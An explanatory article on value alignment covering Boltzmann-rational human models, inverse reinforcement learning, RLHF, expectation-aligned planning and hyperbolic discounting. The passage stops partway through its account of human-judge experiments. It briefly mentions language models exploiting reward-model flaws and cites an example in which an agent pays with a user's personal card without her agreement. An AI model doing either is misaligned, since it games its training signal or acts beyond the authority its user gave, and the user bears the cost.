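# Realistic models of human behaviour and preferences in value alignment

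## How a machine can read preferences from behaviour

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with what people want or value. AI safety researchers working on this problem draw on economics and psychology because a machine has no direct access to a person's wishes. It has to infer them from the instructions people type, the options they pick, the answers they mark as better, and the reasons they give. This inference requires an assumption about how people behave. People don't always choose what is best for them, so a choice isn't always clear evidence of a wish. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan observe in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that, after decades of cognitive science and behavioural economics, an accurate model of how people act on their aims remains an open research topic.

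### Rewards, policies and human models

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a small version of a flight-booking assistant as a game, with eight numbers representing a traveller's tastes. Each number was a weight on a feature of a flight, such as its carrier or price. A flight's score was the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. A rule like this, which gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is, is called a reward function.

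A policy, by contrast, is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. "Always take the JetBlue flight" is a policy. An assistant that had only copied this policy could not book a flight on a route that JetBlue does not fly, but one that had learned how the traveller weighs price against stops could still make a sensible booking. This is why so much research tries to recover the reward function rather than only imitate the behaviour.

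The assistant sees the bookings, though, and not the weights. It connects the two with a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's wishes produce her choices, words or ratings. The main part of this model is the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors the person makes. A planner might always pick the flight with the highest score, occasionally pick at random, or ignore every flight below the fifth line of the screen.

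### Inference in reverse

With a human model in hand, the assistant can work backwards. It assumes how wishes produce choices, observes the choices, and asks which wishes would have made them likely. Bayes' rule makes this exact. The belief in a reward function after a choice is proportional to the belief before it, multiplied by the probability that a person with that reward function would have chosen as she did. In symbols, with r for a candidate reward function and c for the observed choice:

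P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / P(c)

P(r) is the belief before the choice. P(c) is the probability of the choice averaged over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the beliefs add up to one. The designer's assumptions about human behaviour enter the calculation through P(c | r), the human model.

The usual way to fill in that term is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. On this model people choose better options more often, with random error. For two options it reads:

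P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the better of two options. At β = 0, she picks each option half the time. If A is better than B by 1 point, she picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and this share approaches 100% as β grows. Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit model that economists fit to consumer choices.

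Suppose a nonstop flight costs $300 and a flight with one stop costs $200, and the assistant is comparing two candidate reward functions. A hurried traveller loses 1 point for every $100 and 2 points for every stop, so the nonstop flight scores −3 and the one-stop flight −4. A thrifty traveller loses 2 points for every $100 and 1 point for every stop, so the nonstop flight scores −6 and the one-stop flight −5. The assistant starts with a probability of 50% for each, and its designer has set β to 1. The traveller books the nonstop flight. A hurried person would do that 73% of the time and a thrifty one 27% of the time, so the probability that she is hurried rises to 73%. A second identical booking raises it to 88% and a third to 95%.

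If the designer had set β to 3, one booking would have made the machine 95% sure. β controls how much weight the machine gives the evidence, so if it is too high, the machine becomes sure too early.

The formula limits what choices can reveal in two ways. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards. And because β and that difference appear only as a product, choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. Both are questions of identifiability, which is whether the data could, in principle, single out one answer.

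### From actions to comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) followed a proposal Russell made in 1998 and started instead from behaviour that is already optimal, looking for the reward function behind it. They intended this for teaching a machine a skill from a practised performer and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

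They also ran into a problem they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. To choose among reward functions, they used a rule of thumb and preferred the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

Ng and Russell assumed an expert who made no mistakes. By 2008 other researchers had replaced this perfect expert with one who follows the Boltzmann model, whom Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe as "noisily expert" in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The change also helps with degeneracy, because a reward of zero predicts random behaviour under that model, so orderly behaviour is evidence against it. Other ambiguities remain, and a 2018 theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann shows how severe they become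 when the person's errors are also unknown.

A machine can learn from actions only if somebody can perform them. Few people can steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip, but people can recognise a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. One neural network learned a reward function from the answers, using the two-option formula above with each clip's total reward in place of r(A) and r(B). Another learned a policy to maximise this predicted reward, and its new attempts supplied the next clips. Raters typically took three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

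Christiano and his colleagues also slightly adjusted the human model. In the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward between the clips grows. Real raters make mistakes at some steady rate even when the answer is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, went on to shape the chatbots of the 2020s. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence for a language model:

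1. Developers train the model to imitate good answers that people have written.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Without the penalty the model may exploit flaws in the reward model.

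In one example of the comparison step, a rater compared two systems' answers to a question about the president of South Africa. One system answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record whether this was because of the correct name, the caveat or the fuller reply. The reward model has to learn that from many other comparisons.

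Newer methods change parts of this sequence. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. Other developers have an AI system make the comparisons, or use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives Bradley–Terry as the most common objective for reward models. It also warns against treating the labels as ground truth, since a rater under time pressure may reward a confident answer that is wrong. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, pooling many raters' comparisons does not produce a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on whose comparisons were included and how the method combined them.

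### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Bookings and comparisons are only two of the things people do that bear on their wishes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argued that a machine can treat nearly all of them alike, as choices from a set of options. For more than two options the Boltzmann model becomes:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / (sum of exp(β r(option)) over all the options)

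To apply this to a new kind of feedback, a designer has to decide what else the person could have done and what each option means in terms of the machine's own behaviour. Jeon and colleagues call the second step grounding. It is necessary because a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own.

| What the person does | Options she chose from | What the options mean for the machine's behaviour |
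|---|---|---|
| Compares two courses of action | The two on show | Each stands for itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way she could have done it | Each stands for itself |
| Switches a robot off | Off, or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward, or punishment | What the robot did, or what she had expected of it |
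| Writes a reward function | Every function she might have written | The behaviour each produces in the training setting |

The entry for instructions shows why the list of options matters. A robot that stands still literally obeys the order "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and a robot that considers what else she might have said can rule out that she meant this. On the last entry's account, even an objective that a designer has carefully written down is only evidence about the objective she had in mind.

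Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within a certain distance of the best available, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A larger distance means a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing more, but it is not evidence that people's errors follow it. Jeon and colleagues caution that a robot with a wrong human model may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The assumed options can be wrong too, since nobody observes the alternatives a person had in mind.

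Lin and colleagues applied the idea to flight booking. Suppose a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is expensive. From the booking alone, an assistant might infer that she likes expensive flights. Her words suggest that she chose it for the airline, and she might still prefer to pay less, other things being equal. The researchers collected 2,568 such remarks from 813 games between paired players. A model that treated the remarks both as requests and as descriptions of preferences improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over models that treated them only as requests. The researchers had assigned the players their preferences, which makes the inferences easy to check but leaves out the confusion in people's own wishes.

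### Errors that average out and errors that don't

These methods treat human error as noise. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of simulated investors, distinguishes random errors caused by limited ability from biased behaviour, which departs systematically from the best choice. Random errors average out as the data grow, but a systematic bias keeps skewing the machine's inference in the same direction, so more data can make its conclusion worse.

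In the flight example, suppose the one-stop flight at $200 carries a $150 baggage fee that the traveller always overlooks, while the nonstop flight at $300 includes everything. She keeps booking the one-stop flight. The assistant counts the fee, so it treats her as choosing to pay more for a worse flight. It also considers a third candidate for her preferences, in which each $100 spent subtracts 1 point and each stop adds 2. It initially gives this odd candidate a probability of one in a thousand and divides the rest equally between "hurried" and "thrifty". With β at 1, four bookings raise the odd candidate's probability to 79%, and the assistant will begin to seek out stopovers for her. A lower β slows this mistake but does not reverse it.

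*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that estimating β from a person's behaviour is useful, but that a tuned Boltzmann model cannot always capture a systematic bias. Psychologists have documented many such biases, including a pull towards immediate rewards and undue optimism about outcomes. In RLHF, developers typically keep β fixed for all raters and questions, as Horter, Markham and colleagues note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

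Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want. The traveller with the overlooked fee may say truthfully that she wants to save money, while her bookings suggest a taste for costly stopovers. Economists have traditionally trusted choices, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces AI researchers' habit of inferring preferences from behaviour to that tradition. The paper classes direct comparisons between options, the data used in RLHF, as stated preferences. The same Boltzmann formula is used to model both kinds, though people may not err in the same way when they judge as when they act.

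### Two views of alignment

In the specification view, alignment means giving the machine a correct objective, which it then pursues. The mathematician Norbert Wiener expressed the worry behind this view in 1960. He wrote that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

In the interaction view, alignment is a continuing exchange in which person and machine correct their beliefs about each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled such an exchange mathematically as a game in which both players are scored by a reward function that only the person knows, and the person can teach while the machine learns.

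The person's beliefs about the machine matter here as much as the machine's beliefs about her. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue that a foundational cause of misalignment is the gap between what users expect a machine to do with an objective and what it does.

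## Two switches and a user who is wrong about what they do

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses a small example to show the gap between what a user expects and what a machine does. A machine can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the machine can do nothing more after reaching either. The user wants the safe end state, but she thinks each switch leads where the other one does.

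### Why every reward she approves fails

The machine can press the left switch or the right switch. The user believes that left leads to the safe end state, but it leads to the unsafe one. The paper assigns a reward to each action taken in a state. The machine takes no action in either end state, so the only rewards that matter are the ones for pressing left and pressing right.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. The user predicts that the machine will press left and end up safe, so she approves. If the function instead gives 0 for left and 1 for right, she predicts that the machine will end up unsafe, so she rejects the function as a mistake, even though it would lead the machine to safety. She therefore approves only functions that favour left, and a machine that maximises any of these will press left and end up unsafe. Raising the 1 to 100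 changes nothing, because only the order of the two numbers matters.

The only problem here is the user's false belief about what the switches do. The machine can reach the safe end, the user wants something sensible, and she reasons correctly from what she believes.

The example depends on what the user assigns points to. If she could give 1 point to the safe outcome and 0 to the unsafe one, she would still expect the machine to press left, but a machine that knows the wiring would press right and reach the outcome she wants. A machine can therefore do what a user wants despite her false belief about the means, but only if she assigns points to outcomes rather than to the means.

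A reward function that covers every outcome may exist, but a user who misunderstands the task has no reason to prefer it to a shorter one that looks just as good to her. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite earlier research showing that people write their own solution strategies into reward functions, along with their goals. People also leave out outcomes they think are impossible, such as a household robot jumping onto the table.

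### Expectations and Theorem 1

To state the problem exactly, Mechergui and Sreedharan start from what the user expects to happen and treat the reward function as her attempt to bring it about. They need three definitions:

- **Expectation set:** a list of demands on where the machine goes. Each entry names some states and limits how often the machine may visit them, using a comparison sign and a number between 0 and 1. Later visits count for less than early ones. "Never enter the unsafe end" becomes "visits to the unsafe end = 0", and "reach the safe end" becomes "visits to the safe end > 0".
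- **Human-sufficient reward function:** one that looks good enough to the user. Every policy she thinks the machine might choose under it would meet all her expectations, if the world were as she believes.
- **Misspecified reward function:** a human-sufficient one that fails in practice. In the machine's actual situation, at least one of the best policies for it breaks at least one expectation.

Here the objective is misspecified, not the human model. Mechergui and Sreedharan claim only that lists of numerical limits can express any expectation about which states the machine should visit, not that people think in such lists.

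They prove in Theorem 1 that for some combinations of a user's picture of a task, a machine's picture of it and a set of expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. This holds even if the user predicts perfectly which policies are best in her own picture, so reasoning harder would not help her. The proof is the example of the two switches. Giving both switches equal points fails too, because pressing left is then one of the machine's best policies, and a reward function is misspecified if even one of the machine's best policies is bad.

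The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Zhang et al. (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, judge that when an instruction to a robot leaves something out, the reason is often the user's wrong or incomplete assumption about the world, not just ambiguous wording. If they are right, the user with the switches is making an extreme version of a common mistake.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense in this setting to look for the user's one "true" reward function. But her expectations carry over from her picture of the situation to the real one, because the safe end is the right place to be whichever switch leads there. They therefore have the machine look instead for a policy that meets her expectations in the real situation, which they call an expectation-aligned policy, or recognise that none exists.

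### Inverse reward design

This conclusion counts against inverse reward design, a method that Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017. It too treats a written objective as only evidence about the intended one, and it assumes that what the designer wrote produces good behaviour in the setting she was thinking of. With the Boltzmann model, the assumption reads:

P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β × intended reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in the designer's setting)

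Suppose a designer, thinking only of dry floors, writes a reward function for a delivery robot that penalises only distance. This would be sensible under many intended reward functions, including some that treat ice as harmless and others that treat it as disastrous. When the robot encounters ice, it should therefore be unsure what she would want, and it can take the cautious route.

So the method can handle a designer who never thought of ice. But it still looks for a single reward function that suits both the setting she imagined and the real one, and no such function exists when the points are assigned to the two presses.

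### How the machine can recover what she wanted

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm handles two kinds of expectation: states the user wants visited and states she wants avoided. The machine begins with the reward function she wrote and with a model of what she believes about the task. It then works as follows:

1. **Compute the states she may want visited.** If she wants a state visited, every best policy in her picture must visit it, or she would not have approved the reward function. The machine lists all the states that every such policy visits.
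2. **Compute the states she may want avoided.** By the same reasoning, no best policy in her picture can enter a state she wants avoided. The machine lists all the states that none of these policies enters.
3. **Look for a plan that satisfies both lists.** The machine now uses its own, correct picture of the task. If it finds a plan that visits everything on the first list and nothing on the second, it carries out the plan without asking anything.
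4. **Find the states that stand in the way.** If no such plan exists, the machine gives each listed state a penalty that rises above zero only when a plan fails that state, and it looks for the plan with the smallest total penalty. The states with a penalty are the ones worth asking about.
5. **Ask about them.** The questions take the form "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit this state?" A yes turns the state into a fixed requirement, and a no removes it from the list. The machine then returns to step 3.

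The process stops when the machine finds a plan, when it can show that no plan will work, or when it has nothing left to ask about. Each computation is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that existing software can solve quickly.

Both lists are too long on purpose. They contain everything the user cares about and many states she doesn't, so any plan that satisfies both lists also satisfies her.

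In the switches example, the machine does not need to ask any questions. It has the reward function, which gives 1 point for pressing left, and the information that the user believes left leads to safety. If her belief were true, the best policy would reach the safe end and never enter the unsafe one, so the safe end goes on the first list and the unsafe end on the second. In reality, pressing right satisfies both lists, so the machine presses right even though the reward function gives the point for pressing left.

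Questions become necessary when the real situation rules out every plan of this kind. For example, a robot has to take a parcel to the back door. Its user believes that the only way there is through the garden and that a wall blocks the corridor, so the garden goes on the first list and the corridor on the second. In fact the corridor is open and the garden gate is locked. The robot has to ask the user whether it needs to pass through the garden and whether it needs to avoid the corridor. If she answers no to both, it takes the corridor. If she has just had the corridor painted and wants it left alone, the robot reports that it can't deliver the parcel.

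The machine could also have the wrong model of her beliefs. If it assumes that she knows the wiring, it will interpret 1 point for left as a wish to reach the unsafe end. Pressing left then satisfies both of its lists, so the machine sees no conflict to ask her about and presses left.

### Tea, leaves and a ladder

The earlier paper by Mechergui and Sreedharan, *Goal Alignment*, applies the same idea to a user who gives a goal and a plan instead of a reward function. In its example, the user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The nearest tea leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and her goal doesn't specify good ones. But her plan tells the robot to fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top and make the tea.

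The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan. But it can work out what the plan would have achieved if she were right about its abilities. The result would include tea from good leaves, a ladder beside the cupboard, and a robot that had used the ladder. Her real goal must be some part of this result, and the robot has to find out which parts matter to her.

Asking the user "Is tea all you need?" won't work, because she can't list assumptions she has never thought to question. People who order tea don't specify that it should contain water, for example. But she can answer a direct question about a particular fact.

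To choose its questions, the robot looks at why her plan is so long. Making tea from the nearest leaves would take fewer steps, and the trip up the ladder makes sense if she wants the good leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan express this with a version of the Boltzmann model. A fact is more likely to be part of the goal if adding it to the stated goal makes the best plan about as long as the one she gave:

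P(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |length of her plan − length of the best plan that includes the fact|)

The same formula favours the use of the ladder, because that would also explain a long plan. The robot can rule it out only by asking. In ten runs of the tea example, it asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than 8.

They also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, each with one part of the goal deleted at random. In 13 of them the robot asked nothing, because it could achieve everything her plan would have achieved. In the hardest, it asked an average of about 29 out of 55 possible questions. It saved few questions on the block-stacking problems, and in one of these it asked an average of 6.4 out of 7.

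### Tests on grids

For the later algorithm, Mechergui and Sreedharan used five kinds of grid, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal square and avoid certain others. They gave the simulated user a slightly wrong map. For each kind they used four sizes of grid and five random layouts per size. These are the averages for the largest grids:

| Grid | What the user's map has wrong | Squares | Questions asked | Expectations broken by the comparison method |
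|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | A movable walkway is missing | 121 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Obstacles | 121 | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot may use | 144 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle | Where the bad terrain is | 121 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 81 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

In the walkway grid, the machine asked about roughly one square in eight. The number of questions didn't always increase with the size of the grid. In the puddle grids, it fell from 5 with 49 squares to 2.44 with 121. The largest four-room grids took the longest to solve, at under four minutes. Minimax-regret querying, an existing method that also questions the user, failed to solve any problem within the 30 minutes allowed.

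The comparison method in the last column is called inverse reward design, but Mechergui and Sreedharan simplified it heavily. They left out the inference over possible reward functions, which is the core of the original. Instead they took the two lists from their own algorithm, gave high rewards to the states on the first and negative rewards to those on the second, and let the machine maximise the result. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a machine acts on the two lists without asking anything, and is little evidence of how the full 2017 method would have done. The averages are also unstable. In the walkway grid, the average of 3.6 broken expectations has a standard deviation of 3.9.

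The paper's own algorithm broke no expectations, but this is mathematically guaranteed under the experiment's assumptions. No people took part. The program gave the machine the user's exact map and looked up the correct answer to each question the machine asked. The experiment measures how many questions the algorithm needs to ask to avoid breaking expectations.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also assume that the user plans perfectly on her wrong map. In an appendix, they replace this assumption with the Boltzmann model, under which she may have had any reasonably good policy in mind, not only the best. The first list must then include every state that at least one of these policies visits, and the second every state that at least one of them avoids. Both lists grow, so the machine has more to ask about. Assuming that people are more rational than they are would keep the lists short, but the lists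 might not contain everything she wants.

### When the machine doesn't know what she believes

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax the assumption that the machine knows the user's beliefs by giving it a set of possible beliefs instead. Their example is a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. She may have been looking forward to both, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they are unavoidable. The fastest route by metro skips them.

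Tulli and colleagues use "bottleneck" to mean a place that every route to the goal must pass through. The machine collects the bottlenecks from all the pictures the user might have, works out which combinations it can achieve, and plans its questions to minimise their expected number. It asks first about the bottlenecks it can't reach, because it would have to settle these eventually and a single yes means it can't do what she wants.

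With 20 possible user models on grids of 16 squares, this took between 2.0 and 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for a machine that asked about every bottleneck. On grids of 64 squares, it took 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four kinds of grid, and saved no questions in the fourth. Preparatory computation for these larger grids took more than five minutes. The users were again simulated and always answered correctly, and Tulli and colleagues name studies with real people as the next step.

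### The argument for interaction

In the specification view, somebody has to confirm that the objective is correct before the machine pursues it. The user with the switches can't do this, and she can't tell there is a problem because every check she makes passes. She needs the machine to give her some feedback, such as by asking a question or describing what it is about to do. This is the example's best argument for the interaction view.

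In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". In one stage of this process, people express their values and developers turn these into something a system can act on. In the other, called calibration, people and systems detect and correct misalignment. They expect any system without calibration to become misaligned eventually, because people change. For example, a feed that entertains a social media user well will work against her if she later wants to protect her mental health.

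The review is good evidence of how researchers think about alignment, at least up to November 2023, when its literature search ended. It does not test whether systems that keep asking do better than systems that don't.

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, turn the same view into five principles for AI agents that act on a user's behalf:

- **Specification:** the user and the agent reach a shared understanding of what she wants.
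- **Process:** the agent acts, asks, defers or pauses when she would want it to.
- **Evaluation:** she can see whether it succeeded.
- **Adaptation:** it carries the right things forward from one task to the next.
- **Recalibration:** she adjusts her trust and expectations to what it can really do.

In one of their examples, a user in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to Washington. The agent proposes an airport, a price limit and a time of day, and she replies that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. She might not have thought of that figure until she saw the proposal. In another, the agent finds that the company payment account has expired and books the flight with her personal card. She gets the right flight, but she never agreed to pay for it herself. A perfect description of the flight she wanted would not have prevented this.

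Recalibration applies most directly to the problem with the switches. Mechergui and Sreedharan's machine reaches the safe end but doesn't correct the user's false belief, so she will write the same reward function next time. On the interaction view, the machine should also help her correct that belief, for instance by explaining its plan. However, *SPEAR* is a position paper, and its examples illustrate the principles without testing them.

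In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, Horter argues that people want a machine to follow their intentions rather than their literal instructions. A person who tells a robot with a heavy bag of groceries to "just toss it wherever" does not want it to throw the bag at the wall. Horter and her colleagues are working on a robot that looks for signs of a mistake in an instruction. If a user asks for a tomato and there are none in the house, a language model suggests what she might accept instead, and the robot asks her. If she tells it to load the dishwasher and some of the dishes would not survive, it checks with her first. The robot asks before departing from her instruction, so she makes the final decision.

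Programmers have wanted this for a long time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, traces the idea back to "Do What I Mean" software of 1970, which corrected programming errors by guessing what the programmer meant. According to McKinlay and colleagues, the paper found that when people give imperfect orders, machines designed to serve their underlying preferences do better than machines that simply obey. McKinlay and colleagues add that this works only if the machine identifies those preferences correctly, and that overriding a person also needs an ethical justification.

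### The argument for specification

Developers nevertheless write down how they want their systems to behave. Long and Chilton give the example of constitutional AI, which builds written principles into a model's behaviour before release. They call such work necessary, though not sufficient for agents. Written principles apply from the first conversation, before the system has asked anyone anything. People who never use the system can also read them and object to them, which matters because the user is not the only person affected. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that their method serves a user's expectations and does not judge whether these fit society's values. A machine that asked all the right questions would serve a user with harmful wishes as well as it would serve anyone else.

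Written principles can't cover everything, though. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. Defenders of specification can reply that nobody can ask about all of them either.

Answering questions also takes time and patience. Fourteen is already a lot for one trip across a small grid, and a household robot that asked as many for every errand would soon be more trouble than doing the errand oneself. Tulli and colleagues penalize questions heavily for this reason, and McKinlay and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how often a system should check a person's values, given the demands on her attention and privacy. An agent can save earlier answers, but it may apply them too broadly. In Long and Chilton's example, a traveller who accepted an inconvenient airport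 to save $100 on one trip may find that the agent has made this her standing preference.

The most basic argument for specification is that somebody still has to decide how the machine interprets the answers. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm treats every answer as true. If it asked the user with the switches, "Do I need to avoid the unsafe end?", she would correctly say yes. If it asked, "Do I need to avoid the place that the right switch leads to?", she would also say yes, and the machine would rule out the safe end. Her false belief would affect her answer to a question about means just as it affected the reward function. Asking again wouldn't help, because she would give the same answer.

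A person who answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 49% chance of getting fourteen in a row right. A machine could allow for this by treating each answer as evidence rather than fact, but it would then need an estimate of how often people answer wrongly, and about which things. That estimate is another human model, and the designer has to specify it before the conversation starts.

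## Inferring the wishes of someone who gives in to temptation

The user with the two switches goes wrong because she believes something false. People also act against their own wishes even when they know all the facts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A machine could predict his smoking accurately and still be wrong about what he values.

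The main example is a man walking to lunch. He sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop he passes on the way. The machine has to infer from his route which place he prefers.

### Why he changes his mind

Most planning models assume exponential discounting, in which each step of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, such as 0.9. If two rewards are three steps apart, the ratio between their values is the same from any distance, so a person who prefers the later reward from far away still prefers it when the earlier one is in front of him.

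Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have found fits people's choices better, uses a different rule:

value now = reward / (1 + k × delay)

The number k sets how impatient the person is. A reward's value falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and then more and more slowly. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. He also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the 30th day comes, he prefers the $100.

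Suppose the doughnut is worth 5 points to the walker and the café meal 10, and the café is three steps beyond the doughnut shop. With k = 1, the values change as he approaches:

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

Three steps away, he plans to have the meal. At the door, the doughnut is worth twice as much to him as the meal, so he eats it. His tastes stay the same throughout, at 5 for the doughnut and 10 for the meal before discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a result dating back to 1955 that only exponential discounting never produces such reversals.

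### Naive and sophisticated planners

The walker's plan depends on what he expects of himself later as well as on the discount formula. A naive planner thinks his future self will weigh the options as he does now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts that he will change his mind.

Evans and his colleagues put both into one formula. The value of taking action a in state s, seen from d steps earlier, is:

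EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the planner expects to take there. The naive planner predicts a′ as if he would still evaluate the options with a delay of d + 1. The sophisticated planner knows that the delay will be 0 once he is there. Both then act with the usual Boltzmann noise.

The difference appears when the walk starts two steps further back. The doughnut shop on the way is now five steps away and the café eight. Another branch of the doughnut shop is four steps away, down a different street. From here the meal is worth 1.11, a doughnut at the nearer branch 1.00 and a doughnut at the shop on the way 0.83. The naive walker heads for the café and ends up in the shop on the way.

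The sophisticated walker knows he would not get past that shop, so the direct road is worth only 0.83 to him. If a ten-step detour avoids the shop, the meal is worth 0.91, which is still less than the nearer doughnut, so he settles for the doughnut. If the meal were worth 12 points instead of 10, the detour would be worth 1.09 and he would take it. A person who foresees his own temptation may therefore take an indirect route to the café or buy a doughnut sooner.

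The walker may also be wrong about the facts. The model gives him beliefs, such as a 90% chance that a certain noodle shop is open, and updates them by Bayes' rule when he sees more. If he takes a long way round to the café, he could then be avoiding temptation, or he could have wanted noodles and found the shop closed.

### What the route adds

The first machine uses the plain Boltzmann model, with β = 1 and no discounting. It starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses: the doughnut is worth 5 to the walker and the meal 10, or the reverse. When he enters the doughnut shop, the machine assigns a 99.3% probability to his preferring doughnuts, and each further visit raises that probability.

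His route should count against the inference that he prefers doughnuts, since someone who did would have gone to the nearer branch. But that turn added only one step, while giving up a meal worth twice as much would be a far larger mistake. The machine therefore treats the turn as a mistake and still infers that he prefers doughnuts.

A machine that correctly models him as naive, with k = 1, learns much more from the same walk. Suppose the meal is worth M, the doughnut is still worth 5 and there is no noise. He passed up the nearer branch, so M/9 must be greater than 5/5, and M is above 9. He gave in at the door, so M/4 must be less than 5, and M is below 20. The lower limit comes from his route. From the purchase alone, the machine could infer only that M is below 20, and he might not like the café at all.

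Evans and colleagues' program has to infer whether the walker is naive. It computes how likely the observed walk would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, k and noise, for planners who don't discount, naive planners and sophisticated ones. From the walk into the doughnut shop, it infers either that the walker is naive and likes the café somewhat better, or that his choices are very noisy.

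The program can also infer a preference for the option chosen less often. In one test it was given three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by the longer route. It gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. A model that did not allow for changes of mind inferred that he prefers doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

A machine that mistakes temptation for preference can also give bad advice. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, a 2018 paper on people who decide partly by fast habit and partly by slow deliberation, shows that a machine that assumes such people are rational can recommend changes that leave them worse off. A lunch app that accepted the Boltzmann model's conclusion might send the walker straight to the nearer branch.

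### Do people read the walk the same way?

Evans and his colleagues had no record of a walker's true preferences, so they compared the program's inferences with those of human judges. They reasoned that people have a lot of practice at working out what others want in everyday situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw the walker either go into the doughnut shop or take the detour to the café. They had already seen two walks suggesting that he preferred the café, and they knew that his information was accurate. They rated possible explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for the walk into the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation got the highest for the detour. People gave lower ratings to wanting variety or simply liking a long walk.

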